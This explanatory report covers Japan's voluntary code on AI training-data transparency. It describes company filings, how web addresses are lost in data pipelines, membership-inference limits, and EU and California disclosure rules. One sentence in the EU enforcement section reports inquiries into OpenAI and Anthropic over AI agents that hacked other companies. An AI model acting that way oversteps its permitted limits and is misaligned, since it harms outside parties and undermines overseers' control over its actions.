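Google declined Principles 2 and 3 because it believes disclosure by web address doesn't reflect how the technology currently works. ABEJA declined them because it doesn't hold the addresses of the pages in its training datasets. It told people to search its public datasets themselves if they need to. An illustrator could search those for the fox drawing, but even if it isn't there, it could be in datasets that ABEJA hasn't published.

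SB Intuitions will tell rights holders and users whether a web address is in its training or validation data, or among the sources of that data. It has published an online request form and a policy on the scope and likely timing of its answers. But it promises to answer only as far as it considers reasonable, given the records it has kept, so a rights holder could submit a correct request and get no useful information if those records are poor.

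Even so, the promise weakens BSA's claim that Principles 2 and 3 are unworkable, because at least one developer of large language models thinks it can answer some of these questions. Google may not be able to do the same for all its models, which may draw on much more data and on older collections.

The three disclosures also show how differently companies can treat the same code. An illustrator who found a near-copy of the fox could send SB Intuitions a request with some hope of an answer. The illustrator would at least know not to expect an answer from Google or ABEJA, and could avoid paying a lawyer to prepare the request.

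### How much was new

The disclosures seem to have added little about the data itself. Akinai's account identifies no source of training data that the three companies had previously kept secret. Much of the information on crawlers was already public. Google introduced its Google-Extended control in 2023, and SB Intuitions had put its crawler page online by April 2026, half a year before it filed.

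That page is more useful than the Secretariat's specimen, which names a single crawler. SBIntuitionsBot collects pages for AI development. SBIntuitions-SearchBot visits websites when someone asks the company's Sarashina service a question, and SB Intuitions says it doesn't develop AI with what this crawler reads. A newspaper could therefore block the first and allow the second, and Sarashina may then link to its articles in an answer.

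An SB Intuitions engineer had also explained publicly why the company runs its own crawler. The slide deck *独自日本語Webコーパス構築のための巡回クロール基盤構築* (Ishihara, 2026) describes the limits of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. Only about 5% of the archive is in Japanese. Common Crawl also caps the number of addresses it collects from each domain, so it may miss much of a useful Japanese site. A rights holder could learn from the slides that SB Intuitions may crawl a Japanese website more deeply than Common Crawl does. Under Principle 1, the company could have written only "Conducted" about its crawling, as the specimen does.

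Most of the new information concerned how the companies would respond to people who ask. SB Intuitions published a policy and a place to send requests. Google refused in writing and gave reasons that engineers and customers can examine. ABEJA said it doesn't hold the addresses, which may be the most revealing disclosure because it concerns the company's records as well as its policy. People can now ask whether ABEJA will keep the addresses for its next model.

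Companies can also address the issues the Code covers without filing. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have announced support for a shared robots.txt instruction that lets a website refuse AI training, according to ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ* (November 1, 2026). An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the company would implement it too. An illustrator with a website could then add one instruction instead of looking up each company's crawler, although the usual limits of robots.txt would still apply.

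BSA had told the government in January that technology companies and creative industries were working on such signals together, and worried that the Code might undermine this work. So far, the Code and this work seem compatible. The Code asks companies to follow machine-readable instructions and publish whether they do, and a common instruction would be easier for companies to follow and for website owners to check.

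## Can a developer tell whether a web page was in its training data?

A developer can often tell whether a web page was in its training data if it kept each page's address with the text and saved a copy of the final training data. If it discarded the addresses, it usually can't tell, and no test of the finished model reliably shows whether the page was included.

### What the companies filed

Google wrote that disclosure by web address does not reflect "current technical reality", and Akinai lists Google's three reasons. First, a foundation model does not keep its training data intact as a database would, so it contains neither the original pages nor their addresses. Second, Google currently has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used a particular address in training. Third, publishing this information could reveal trade secrets or sensitive safety details.

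Google's wording closely follows the Cabinet Office's English version of the Code, which lets a company skip a principle that is "inconsistent with technological realities".

ABEJA's stated reason is that it doesn't hold the web addresses its training datasets came from. SB Intuitions will answer to the extent it considers reasonable, given its records. These positions are easier to judge if you know what happens to an address between the crawler and the model.

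### From a web page to a model

Suppose a writer posts a short story on a personal website, and SB Intuitions' crawler finds a link to it. According to Ishihara's slides, a database lists the addresses the crawler knows about and marks the ones it has visited. Before each visit, the system removes sites on a blacklist and checks robots.txt for rules aimed at either SB Intuitions' crawler or OpenAI's. If the writer had blocked only OpenAI's crawler, the story would presumably stay out of this collection too.

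The crawler downloads the page, and another program extracts the story from the surrounding code. This program skips pages that returned an error, files that aren't web pages and any text shorter than 20 characters. It could skip a page with one drawing and a very short title, because the company is collecting text.

The program then saves the story as a record with five fields: text, address, download date, language and domain. At this point, SB Intuitions could easily tell the writer whether and when it had collected the page.

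The address is more likely to disappear in the later steps, which vary between developers. Most developers filter the text again to remove spam and other poor material. ABEJA's lawyer told the expert panel on April 23 that a developer might delete, say, half of what it downloads, according to the minutes. A crawler sent to collect a newspaper's articles also picks up many other pages, which the developer has to remove.

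The next step is deduplication. The same text often appears on several websites, and a model trained on too many copies may memorise it, so a program looks for copies and keeps one. If a fan has reposted the story, the program may keep the fan's copy and delete the writer's. The developer could then truthfully tell the writer that their web address isn't in the final data, even though the model trained on the story.

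The developer mixes the remaining web text with books, program code and other material, and may use only a sample of each. Finally, the training program cuts the text into tokens and feeds them to the model. Training doesn't require the page's web address, so the developer can drop it at this step or much earlier without making the model worse. If the developer stops the run early, a page in the final mix may never be used for training.

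If a developer says "yes" when asked whether a page was in its training data, it could mean that its crawler downloaded the page, that the page was kept in the final data mix, or that the model trained on it. A company that answers a disclosure request should specify which of these it checked.

### The data and the model

Google's first reason is a fair description of how models work, but Principle 2 concerns whether an address is in the data used for training or validation. A developer would check its records for that, and could do so before training began, when there was no model to search.

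BSA made the same argument as Google at the April hearings. Atsushi Okada pointed out that BSA had called disclosure technically unfeasible in its written opinion, but had also said there that models do not "necessarily" store their training data. According to the April 21 minutes, Okada asked whether disclosure was impossible or could work in some cases, and noted that a similar public comment had described it only as very difficult.

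JEITA also argued that web addresses disappear when a model compresses its training data into parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It added that companies don't keep a database of the addresses they trained on. The second point is relevant to the Code, but it describes a choice about record-keeping.

Google's second reason is stronger than its first. According to Akinai, Google says it has no reliable way of telling outsiders about the addresses, but doesn't claim to have lost them. A large company could easily be in this position if many teams had prepared data for different models over several years, each in its own format. If the company quickly searched only some of those files, it might miss the page and give a false answer to someone preparing a lawsuit.

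Still, Google's Search Console lets website owners check whether a page is in its search index. This suggests that Google has the skills to build a similar lookup for the training data of future models. But Google built the index to find pages by address and had no commercial need to search its training data this way, so the comparison doesn't show that the lookup would be cheap or would work for models it has already trained.

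The third reason depends on how many questions people ask. One answer about one short story reveals very little about Google's methods, but a competitor that could ask about 100,000 web addresses might learn which sites Google prefers and which it filters out. The Code's conditions for requests, and the caps it allows, already reduce this risk.

### What ABEJA told the panel

ABEJA's lawyer gave the most detailed account of why a developer may have no record of the page addresses it crawled. To collect a newspaper's articles, an engineer gives the crawler the address of the paper's front page, and the crawler follows the links from there. The developer therefore has a list of front pages but not of articles. The lawyer said that, as far as they knew, ordinary crawlers don't automatically log the address of every page they download.

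A crawler can store each page's address with its text, although some may not. WARC, a file format that web archives have used for years, stores the address and time of capture with each page. SB Intuitions also keeps the address next to the text in its records, a link that ABEJA's lawyer said no existing system provided.

The lawyer also said that storing the addresses would require a lot of server space. SB Intuitions' figures allow a rough check. Its crawler fetches about 69 pages a second, or around 6 million a day. If an average address takes up 100 bytes, a year of addresses would take up about 220 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive external drive. A developer that crawls a hundred times as much would need 22 terabytes, which is still small compared with the space needed for the pages themselves.

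Filtering was a better objection. If a developer deletes half of its downloads, a list of everything it downloaded doesn't show what it trained on. But if the developer keeps each page's address attached to its text, a filter that deletes the text also deletes the address, and the addresses left at the end are those of the pages in the final mix. The developer then doesn't need a separate log of every deletion, which the lawyer had concluded would be necessary and could be expensive and perhaps too slow to run.

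None of this helps with data that ABEJA has already collected. When Ueno asked about past crawls, the lawyer replied that their history is unknown without logs.

Okada had already asked whether a developer could at least confirm that it had pointed its crawler at a particular domain. ABEJA's lawyer said this was technically possible, but might still reveal know-how. Tamura later suggested other rough answers, such as that a developer collects from the whole web and so probably has the page, or that it stopped collecting before the page existed. The lawyer thought companies could often give these too. JEITA declined to say what level of detail would be workable, because any level would require a contact point and procedures.

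This exchange makes ABEJA's filing look incomplete. The Code's example of a Principle 2 request is about a domain, and ABEJA's lawyer had told the panel that developers could technically answer such a request. ABEJA says it doesn't hold the addresses, which explains why it can't answer about a page but not why it won't answer about a domain. It may have other reasons, since its lawyer also worried about large numbers of requests and about having to decide who owns a work. It may also have relied on datasets that other people crawled. The filing would be more convincing if ABEJA had included any such reasons.

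### Lookups that already work

Common Crawl publishes an index of its archive. Anyone can enter a page's address and see whether Common Crawl copied it and on what dates. The index also gives the location of each copy in the archive, so the writer could check which copies contain the story.

If a developer says which Common Crawl releases it used, the writer can search the index for the page without sending a request. The index can't show whether the developer later filtered the page out, but if the page is missing from all of those releases, the developer didn't get that copy from Common Crawl.

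OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches training data for text instead of web addresses. It works with the institute's OLMo language models, whose training data is public. The tool finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in that data, and shows the documents that contain them. It does this within seconds, although the data runs to trillions of tokens, because the institute indexed the text in advance.

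OLMoTrace searches the training data, as a developer would to answer a disclosure request, and doesn't examine the model itself. A text search would find the fan's copy of the short story, which a search for the writer's web address would miss. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from that document, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of others.

Outsiders can't use such a tool on a company's private data, but the company could run one internally and report only the result. Doing so would go further than the Code asks, because the Code generally doesn't cover questions about whether a work is in the data.

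### Where records fall short

Even a careful developer sometimes can't tell whether a page was in its training data, because a company that sold it a dataset may have removed the web addresses, perhaps to hide its own sources. The developer could ask for them in its next contract, but it can't recover them from the text it already has.

Synthetic data causes a different problem. Suppose a developer has another model read the short story and write ten similar ones for training. None of the ten appeared on a web page. Unless the developer recorded the source text, it would not find the writer's web address, even though the writer's work had influenced the data.

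Records can also be wrong. Ishihara describes a bug in which two parts of SB Intuitions' system calculated differently where in the database an address belonged. When the crawler fetched a page, the system updated the wrong entry, so the page was still listed as unvisited and the crawler kept fetching it. Because the system produced no error message, the engineers noticed late, and they had to rebuild the whole table. Anyone who checked the table for the writer's address before then could have answered "no" about a page the crawler had downloaded several times.

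Searching SB Intuitions' text records would have been safer, because each record contains the page itself. The table of known addresses can also include pages that the crawler found links to but never visited.

One public comment asked the government to state that companies may answer "unknown" if they have no log or if checking would be very expensive. "Unknown" would be a better answer than a confident "no" based on poor records. But the Code covers only information that a company can easily check, so a company that discards the web addresses has to answer fewer questions than one that keeps them.

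### Testing the model from outside

If the developer can't or won't answer, the writer could try membership inference, which tests a model for signs that it trained on a particular text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so the tester can run the story through the model and measure how well it predicts the actual words. Models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than other text, so an unusually good score suggests that the story was in the training data.

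It is hard to decide what counts as an unusually good prediction. A model may predict a story well without having trained on it, because the story is full of stock phrases or quotes a famous poem. The strongest methods correct for this by training many comparison models, some with the text and some without it. A writer can't afford to do that for a commercial chatbot, and many chatbots don't provide the probabilities used in the test.

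Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested one of the strongest methods in 2025, on models with up to a billion parameters. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would pick the right one less than 70% of the time in practical settings, compared with 50% for guessing. It is especially weak for checking a single story, because many of its results for individual texts depended on random differences between training runs and were about as stable as a coin flip.

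Errors also add up when a publisher tests a whole archive. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 articles were in the training data, and the test detects 20% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 200 articles correctly and 450 incorrectly, so most of the publisher's accusations would be false.

The evidence is much stronger if a model can reproduce a long text. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. A model couldn't do that by chance, so text can survive inside a model even if, as Google points out, a model isn't a database. But Harry Potter is one of the most copied and quoted books in the world. A model would normally memorise much less of a short story that appeared once on a small website, and even a perfect reproduction wouldn't show which web address the text came from.

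### Which answers are practical

What a company can reasonably tell the writer depends mostly on how it got its data and what it saved:

| Developer | Did it crawl the domain? | Did it collect the page? | Is the page in the final training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs its own crawler and keeps addresses with the text throughout | Yes, it can tell | Yes | Yes |
| Runs its own crawler but drops the addresses before filtering | Yes, if it saved the crawl list | Only if it saved the crawl records | No |
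| Uses known Common Crawl releases | It can check the public index | It can check the public index | Only if it kept the addresses after filtering |
| Bought data without addresses | Only if the seller can tell | Only if the seller can tell | Not by address, but it could search for the text |
| Adapts another company's model | Only for data it added | Only for data it added | Only for data it added |

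Most developers that run a crawler should realistically be able to say at least whether they crawled a given domain, because they had to choose where to send the crawler and a list of starting sites is short. That answer would be useful for a small personal website like the writer's. But a crawler can also reach sites that aren't on the list, so a developer should check its crawl records before answering "no".

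SB Intuitions should be able to go further and say whether this crawler collected a particular page. It can tell whether the page reached a particular model only if the address stayed with the text through the later steps. Even then, it should check which of its crawlers visited the page, because it doesn't develop AI with pages that its search crawler reads.

Developers that have already trained a model without keeping addresses may only be able to give a rough answer. The date they stopped collecting data is probably the easiest detail to provide, and it can settle some cases. If the writer posted the story in June and the developer collected its last page in March, the story can't have come from that website.

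## How does the code compare with EU and California rules?

The EU and California legally require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, while Japan asks for an outline that companies can decline to give. The EU rules require the most detail about where the data came from. Japan's Code covers more of how companies handle infringing output, and it is the only one of the three with a set procedure for individual questions about a web page.

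### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a web page with the current legal text, sets out two duties on training data. Under Article 53(1)(c), a model's developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under Article 53(1)(d), it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it trained the model on. (The Act calls the developer a "provider", a word that Japan's Code uses differently.)

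The copyright policy matters because EU law, unlike Article 30-4, lets owners opt out. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, even commercially, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For material on the web, the reservation should be in a form that software can read, such as a robots.txt rule. The illustrator's note forbidding AI training, which has no effect by itself in Japan, might count as a reservation in the EU, but German courts have disagreed over whether a sentence in ordinary language is machine-readable.

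Developers must identify and respect these opt-outs. A non-binding recital in the Act applies this duty even to training outside the EU. A developer that ignored opt-outs while training a model in Tokyo could therefore have acted lawfully under Article 30-4 but could still face legal problems when it offers the model in Europe. Legal scholars dispute whether the Act can extend EU copyright rules this far.

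A developer can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that it complies with the AI Act. *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the law firm Clifford Chance, recommends the code as a practical guide to compliance. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to keep a copyright policy up to date, avoid paywalled pages and known pirate sites, follow robots.txt, limit infringing output and appoint a contact for complaints.

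These promises closely resemble the measures in Principle 1, early drafts of which cited the EU promises as a model. But a company that signs in the EU commits to taking the steps, while one that follows Principle 1 only reports whether it has taken them. Rights holders may see less under the EU chapter, which encourages but doesn't require companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy. Signing is voluntary, and in 2025 Meta refused, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

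### The EU template

Developers must write the public summary on a form that the Commission issued on July 24, 2025, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The amount of detail depends on the source of the data:

| Source | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name of each and a link |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has licences, and for which media |
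| Other private datasets | Names only if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Crawled pages | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, collection dates, types of website and a list of domains |
| Users' data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it, if they are on the market |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type the developer used. The Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders who signed the licences already know about them, but a photographer whose agency signed on their behalf may not know.

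The most demanding rule requires developers to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by how much content each supplied. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission did not require a list of individual works because it thought that would go beyond a "summary".

The ranking favours large websites, so the illustrator's thirty-page site would probably be missing from the list. If someone with a legitimate interest asks about an unlisted domain, the Commission recommends that the developer tell them whether it scraped and used protected content from that domain. This is very close to the Japanese Code's example of a Principle 2 request. The EU version is open to more people, since they don't have to be preparing a lawsuit or promise to limit how they use the answer. But it is only a recommendation, and a developer that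 ignores it does not have to explain why.

A developer has to record which domain each page came from to rank domains by content. It could use the same record to answer a question about a single domain, so Google's refusal of all such questions in Japan is harder to justify for its newer models.

The EU form leaves out RAG data unless the model learns from it, so on this point newspapers get more from the Japanese outline.

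Since August 2, 2025, developers have had to publish the summary by the time they put a new model on the EU market. For older models, they have until August 2, 2027, and may leave out information that is lost or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided they justify each gap. If they train a model further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change.

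Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly. It doesn't check whether a particular work is in the data, so the illustrator would still have to investigate that alone.

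### What has changed in the EU in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's updated text marks the passages that changed and shows no changes to Article 53. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that companies had asked for more time, but lawmakers kept August 2, 2026 as the start date for enforcement. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission has since been able to inspect models, restrict market access and impose fines.

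The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as September 1 and says the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright. These could be two batches, but Mätzler, a lawyer who works on AI Act compliance, is probably the better source for the date.

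Other enforcement news has less to do with copyright. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked other companies. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft rules on fines, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which it can fine a company, up to a limit of ten years. A developer could therefore be fined for a poor summary long after publishing it. None of these accounts mentions a fine for a poor summary so far.

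### How well developers have complied in the EU

In the first months, many developers made little effort to disclose their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an opinion piece from December 2025, complained that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data in the documents accompanying new models.

The threat of fines seems to have helped. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that looks for the summaries and grades them, had found 39 by August 7, 2026, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 by December, although some of the increase came from new models. The group thinks another 46 models need a summary and lack one, including the video generators Sora 2 from OpenAI and Veo 3.1 from Google. This judgement is preliminary, and the AI Office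 may disagree.

Quality has improved less. In August, AIAL found that no developer had listed the specific domains it crawled, even though the form asks for them. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't say which release, so a writer wouldn't know which part of the archive to search for their page. Some, including the French company Mistral, hadn't even named their crawlers.

AIAL gives each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights. The French developer Pleias received an A+ for both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and Midjourney's image and video models received a D and a D+. Two image models from Bria AI received a B+ and an A+, so a commercial developer can publish a useful summary. The grades measure how complete and clear a summary is, but AIAL can't check whether it is true.

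AIAL had to find most of the summaries by hand. As the blogger Maynard points out, nobody keeps an official register of them. Japan handles this better, because the Secretariat links to every company's disclosure from one list.

### California's twelve items

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, covers anyone who builds a generative AI system for the public or substantially modifies one, for instance by training it further. The developer must post documentation on its website before making the system available to Californians, whether or not they pay. The law reaches back to systems released since January 1, 2022. Legislators later corrected some wording but kept the list of items, which appears in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*:

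1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. The number of data points, which can be a range
4. The types of data points
5. Whether the data include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information
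9. Whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data
10. When the data were collected
11. When the developer first used them
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

California's law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It has no general exemption for small companies or open-source models.

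The developer only has to give a "high-level summary", which the law doesn't define. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup argues that one collective summary of all the datasets may not be enough, because readers couldn't tell which owner supplied which dataset. In practice, companies have disclosed only general information. For example, Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) answers the first item with "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", so a photographer couldn't tell from that answer whose pictures the company used.

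Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic did not name any datasets in their first statements. Both companies acknowledged that their data may include copyrighted material, and Anthropic added that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler.

Companies have little reason to write more detailed summaries. California's AB 2013 contains no penalties, so the state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosures. An illustrator could sue under the same law only after losing money or property because of the violation, and it would be hard to prove that a vague summary caused such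 a loss.

### xAI's court challenge

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has asked the federal courts to strike the law down. It makes two main arguments, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. One is that the state would be taking its trade secrets without paying for them. The other is that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.

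Sokhansanj doubts xAI's trade-secret argument because OpenAI and Anthropic published their statements without apparent difficulty. If California accepts such general statements, xAI would have to show why it can't write one without revealing trade secrets. xAI has a stronger argument about older models, because companies built them before the law existed and may reasonably have expected to keep their data confidential.

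The free-speech argument depends on how strictly judges review the law. xAI wants them to uphold it only if California has a compelling reason for the law and has tailored it closely to that reason. California says the summaries are ordinary facts about a product, which states have more freedom to make companies disclose. In early March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

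xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief on July 22 in support of the law, which it describes in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18. One of its judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court hadn't published a decision by November 28, Popular AI reports, so the duty still applies.

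Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports experts' fears that a broad ruling would endanger disclosure laws across the United States, including those unrelated to training data. California's best defence is to argue that the law requires too little disclosure to harm xAI, but a summary that reveals nothing valuable to a competitor is unlikely to be much help to creators such as illustrators. Japan's Code avoids this kind of dispute because it is voluntary.

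### The California bill on individual works

Another bill, AB 412, would have come much closer to Japan's Principle 2. It would have let copyright owners ask a developer which of their works it had trained on, and sue if it didn't provide the list. According to the legislative database LegiPlex, the bill exempted developers that published all their training data for free.

Legislators postponed A.B. 412 in July 2025. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, Mullin (2025) welcomed the delay on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that saw the bill as a threat to small developers. In December, an OpenAI representative urged lawmakers not to require such answers and pointed to the company's deals with news organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Legislators had until the end of August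 2026 to pass the bill. BSA told the Japanese government that month that the bill had failed, and there is no sign that it became law.

### OpenAI's two summaries

OpenAI has published training-data summaries under both the EU and California laws. Its EU summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers a single model, while its California summary, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers the company's systems together.

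In the EU document, OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and one public dataset, Common Crawl. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It also says it follows robots.txt and uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which sites to exclude. In the California document, OpenAI reports "trillions of tokens" and sorts the data into public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Goodwin noted in January that the California document didn't explain how OpenAI collects public data.

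The dates in the two documents also seem to conflict. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data around 2018, according to Popular AI, but its EU summary gives the collection period for crawled data as "Approximately March 2013 – May 2026". OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so it is unclear whether someone else collected the earliest pages or the date refers to something other than collection.

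OpenAI also avoided the two EU questions that would probably interest rights holders most. It named categories such as "document-hosting and sharing services" instead of listing domains. When asked whether it had commercially licensed data from rights holders, it left "yes" and "no" unticked, added a box marked "Other" and wrote about broad partnerships.

OpenAI still produced a more useful document when it filled in the EU form. In doing so, it gathered most of the information about data that it would need for a Japanese outline, so the effort of gathering it is a poor reason for not filing in Japan.

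### The three sets of rules side by side

The Japanese column in this table follows the Cabinet Office's English version of the Code.

| | EU | California | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law | Binding law, under challenge in court | Voluntary, comply or explain |
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI for the public, including those that substantially modify it | Developers and providers of generative AI for the public |
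| Level of detail | A fixed form with set questions | A "high-level summary" of twelve items | A general outline, with specimen answers |
| Named sources | Large public datasets and top domains | Sources or owners, in practice broad categories | No list of domains; the specimen names a public dataset |
| Individual inquiries | Recommended, by domain | None | Principles 2 and 3, by web address |
| Trade secrets | The form asks for less where secrets are likely | No express exemption | Companies may withhold them |
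| Open source | No exemption from the summary or copyright policy | No general exemption | No exemption |
| Sanctions | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own; the state can probably sue under another law | None |

Japan's Code is more demanding than the EU and California rules in several ways. A company that declines disclosure requests under the Code should explain why, whereas it can ignore the EU's disclosure recommendation without explanation. The Code also covers businesses that run an app on someone else's model. In the EU, the model developer is responsible for the training-data summary, and California's law covers an app's operator only if the operator builds or substantially modifies a system.

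Japan and the EU both ask companies to name their crawlers, but California doesn't. Japan goes a little further than the EU form by also asking companies to announce changes to how each crawler behaves.

For AI output, Japan's outline covers filters, watermarks and warnings to users, which neither the EU summary nor California's list includes. The EU deals with some of this in the copyright chapter and in a separate article of the AI Act on marking AI-generated content, while an illustrator in Japan can expect to find a company's answers on one page.

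Japan's code asks for less information about the data itself. The outline it calls for doesn't include a list of domains or the amount of data, and developers don't have to say whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, as they do in California. Japan also has nobody to check the answers, although developers still aren't completing the EU form properly despite the AI Office's checks.

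### One image model in three places

Suppose a Japanese company with 40 employees launches an image generator in Japan, the EU and California. It trained the model on 280 million pictures its own crawler collected from 200,000 domains and 20 million it licensed from a photo agency.

The company first has to work out whether the EU rules apply. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that turns text into images normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ calculations, and a small company's model might fall below that. If the model counts, the company must have a copyright policy and fill in the form. It ticks the range of 1 million to 1 billion images, names its crawler and describes how it respects opt-outs. A small company may list 5% of the domains it crawled or 1,000, whichever is lower, so this one lists 1,000 of its 200,000. A large company would have to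 list 20,000. For the licensed pictures, the company only has to tick two boxes and need not name the agency.

For California, the company gives the number of pictures, at least as a range, and discloses that many are under copyright and that some were licensed. If the pictures show identifiable people, it may also have to disclose that the data includes personal information. Naming the agency would be the safest way to answer the item on sources or owners, but if the company follows OpenAI's example, it will write "licensed photo libraries".

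In Japan, the company can choose not to file. If it files, it reports that it crawled the web and licensed a private dataset, names its crawler, and describes its output filter, watermark and complaints contact. It also states whether it will answer disclosure requests.

If the fox drawing is on the illustrator's own small website, the site is unlikely to be among the 1,000 domains on the EU list and won't appear in the California statement. The illustrator's best chance of an answer is then a request under Principle 2, if the company has agreed to accept such requests. If the drawing is on a large social network, the EU list may well include that network, but that is very little evidence about whether the company used the drawing.

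A company could use one web page for Japan, the EU and California, but not a single short text. It would have to start with the EU form, which is compulsory. That form has optional boxes for extra information, which could hold the items that only California requires, such as the purpose of the datasets and the date of first use. The law firm Weil (2025) drew up a form for California's AB 2013 that borrows wording from the EU template, so at least some lawyers expect companies to reuse their answers.

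The Japanese part would need more additions, including the model's architecture, the output safeguards, a statement that the company accepts the Code, and its policy on requests. The company could put these on a Japanese page and link to the EU summary for the data, though many illustrators would need a translation of the summary. The company would also have to update its disclosures before each substantial change for California and every six months for the EU if it keeps training the model, and review them yearly for Japan.

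This would partly address the Japan Association of New Economy's complaint about duplicate reports. If the company completes the EU form as the Commission intended, Japanese rights holders would also get a list of domains, which the Code doesn't call for.
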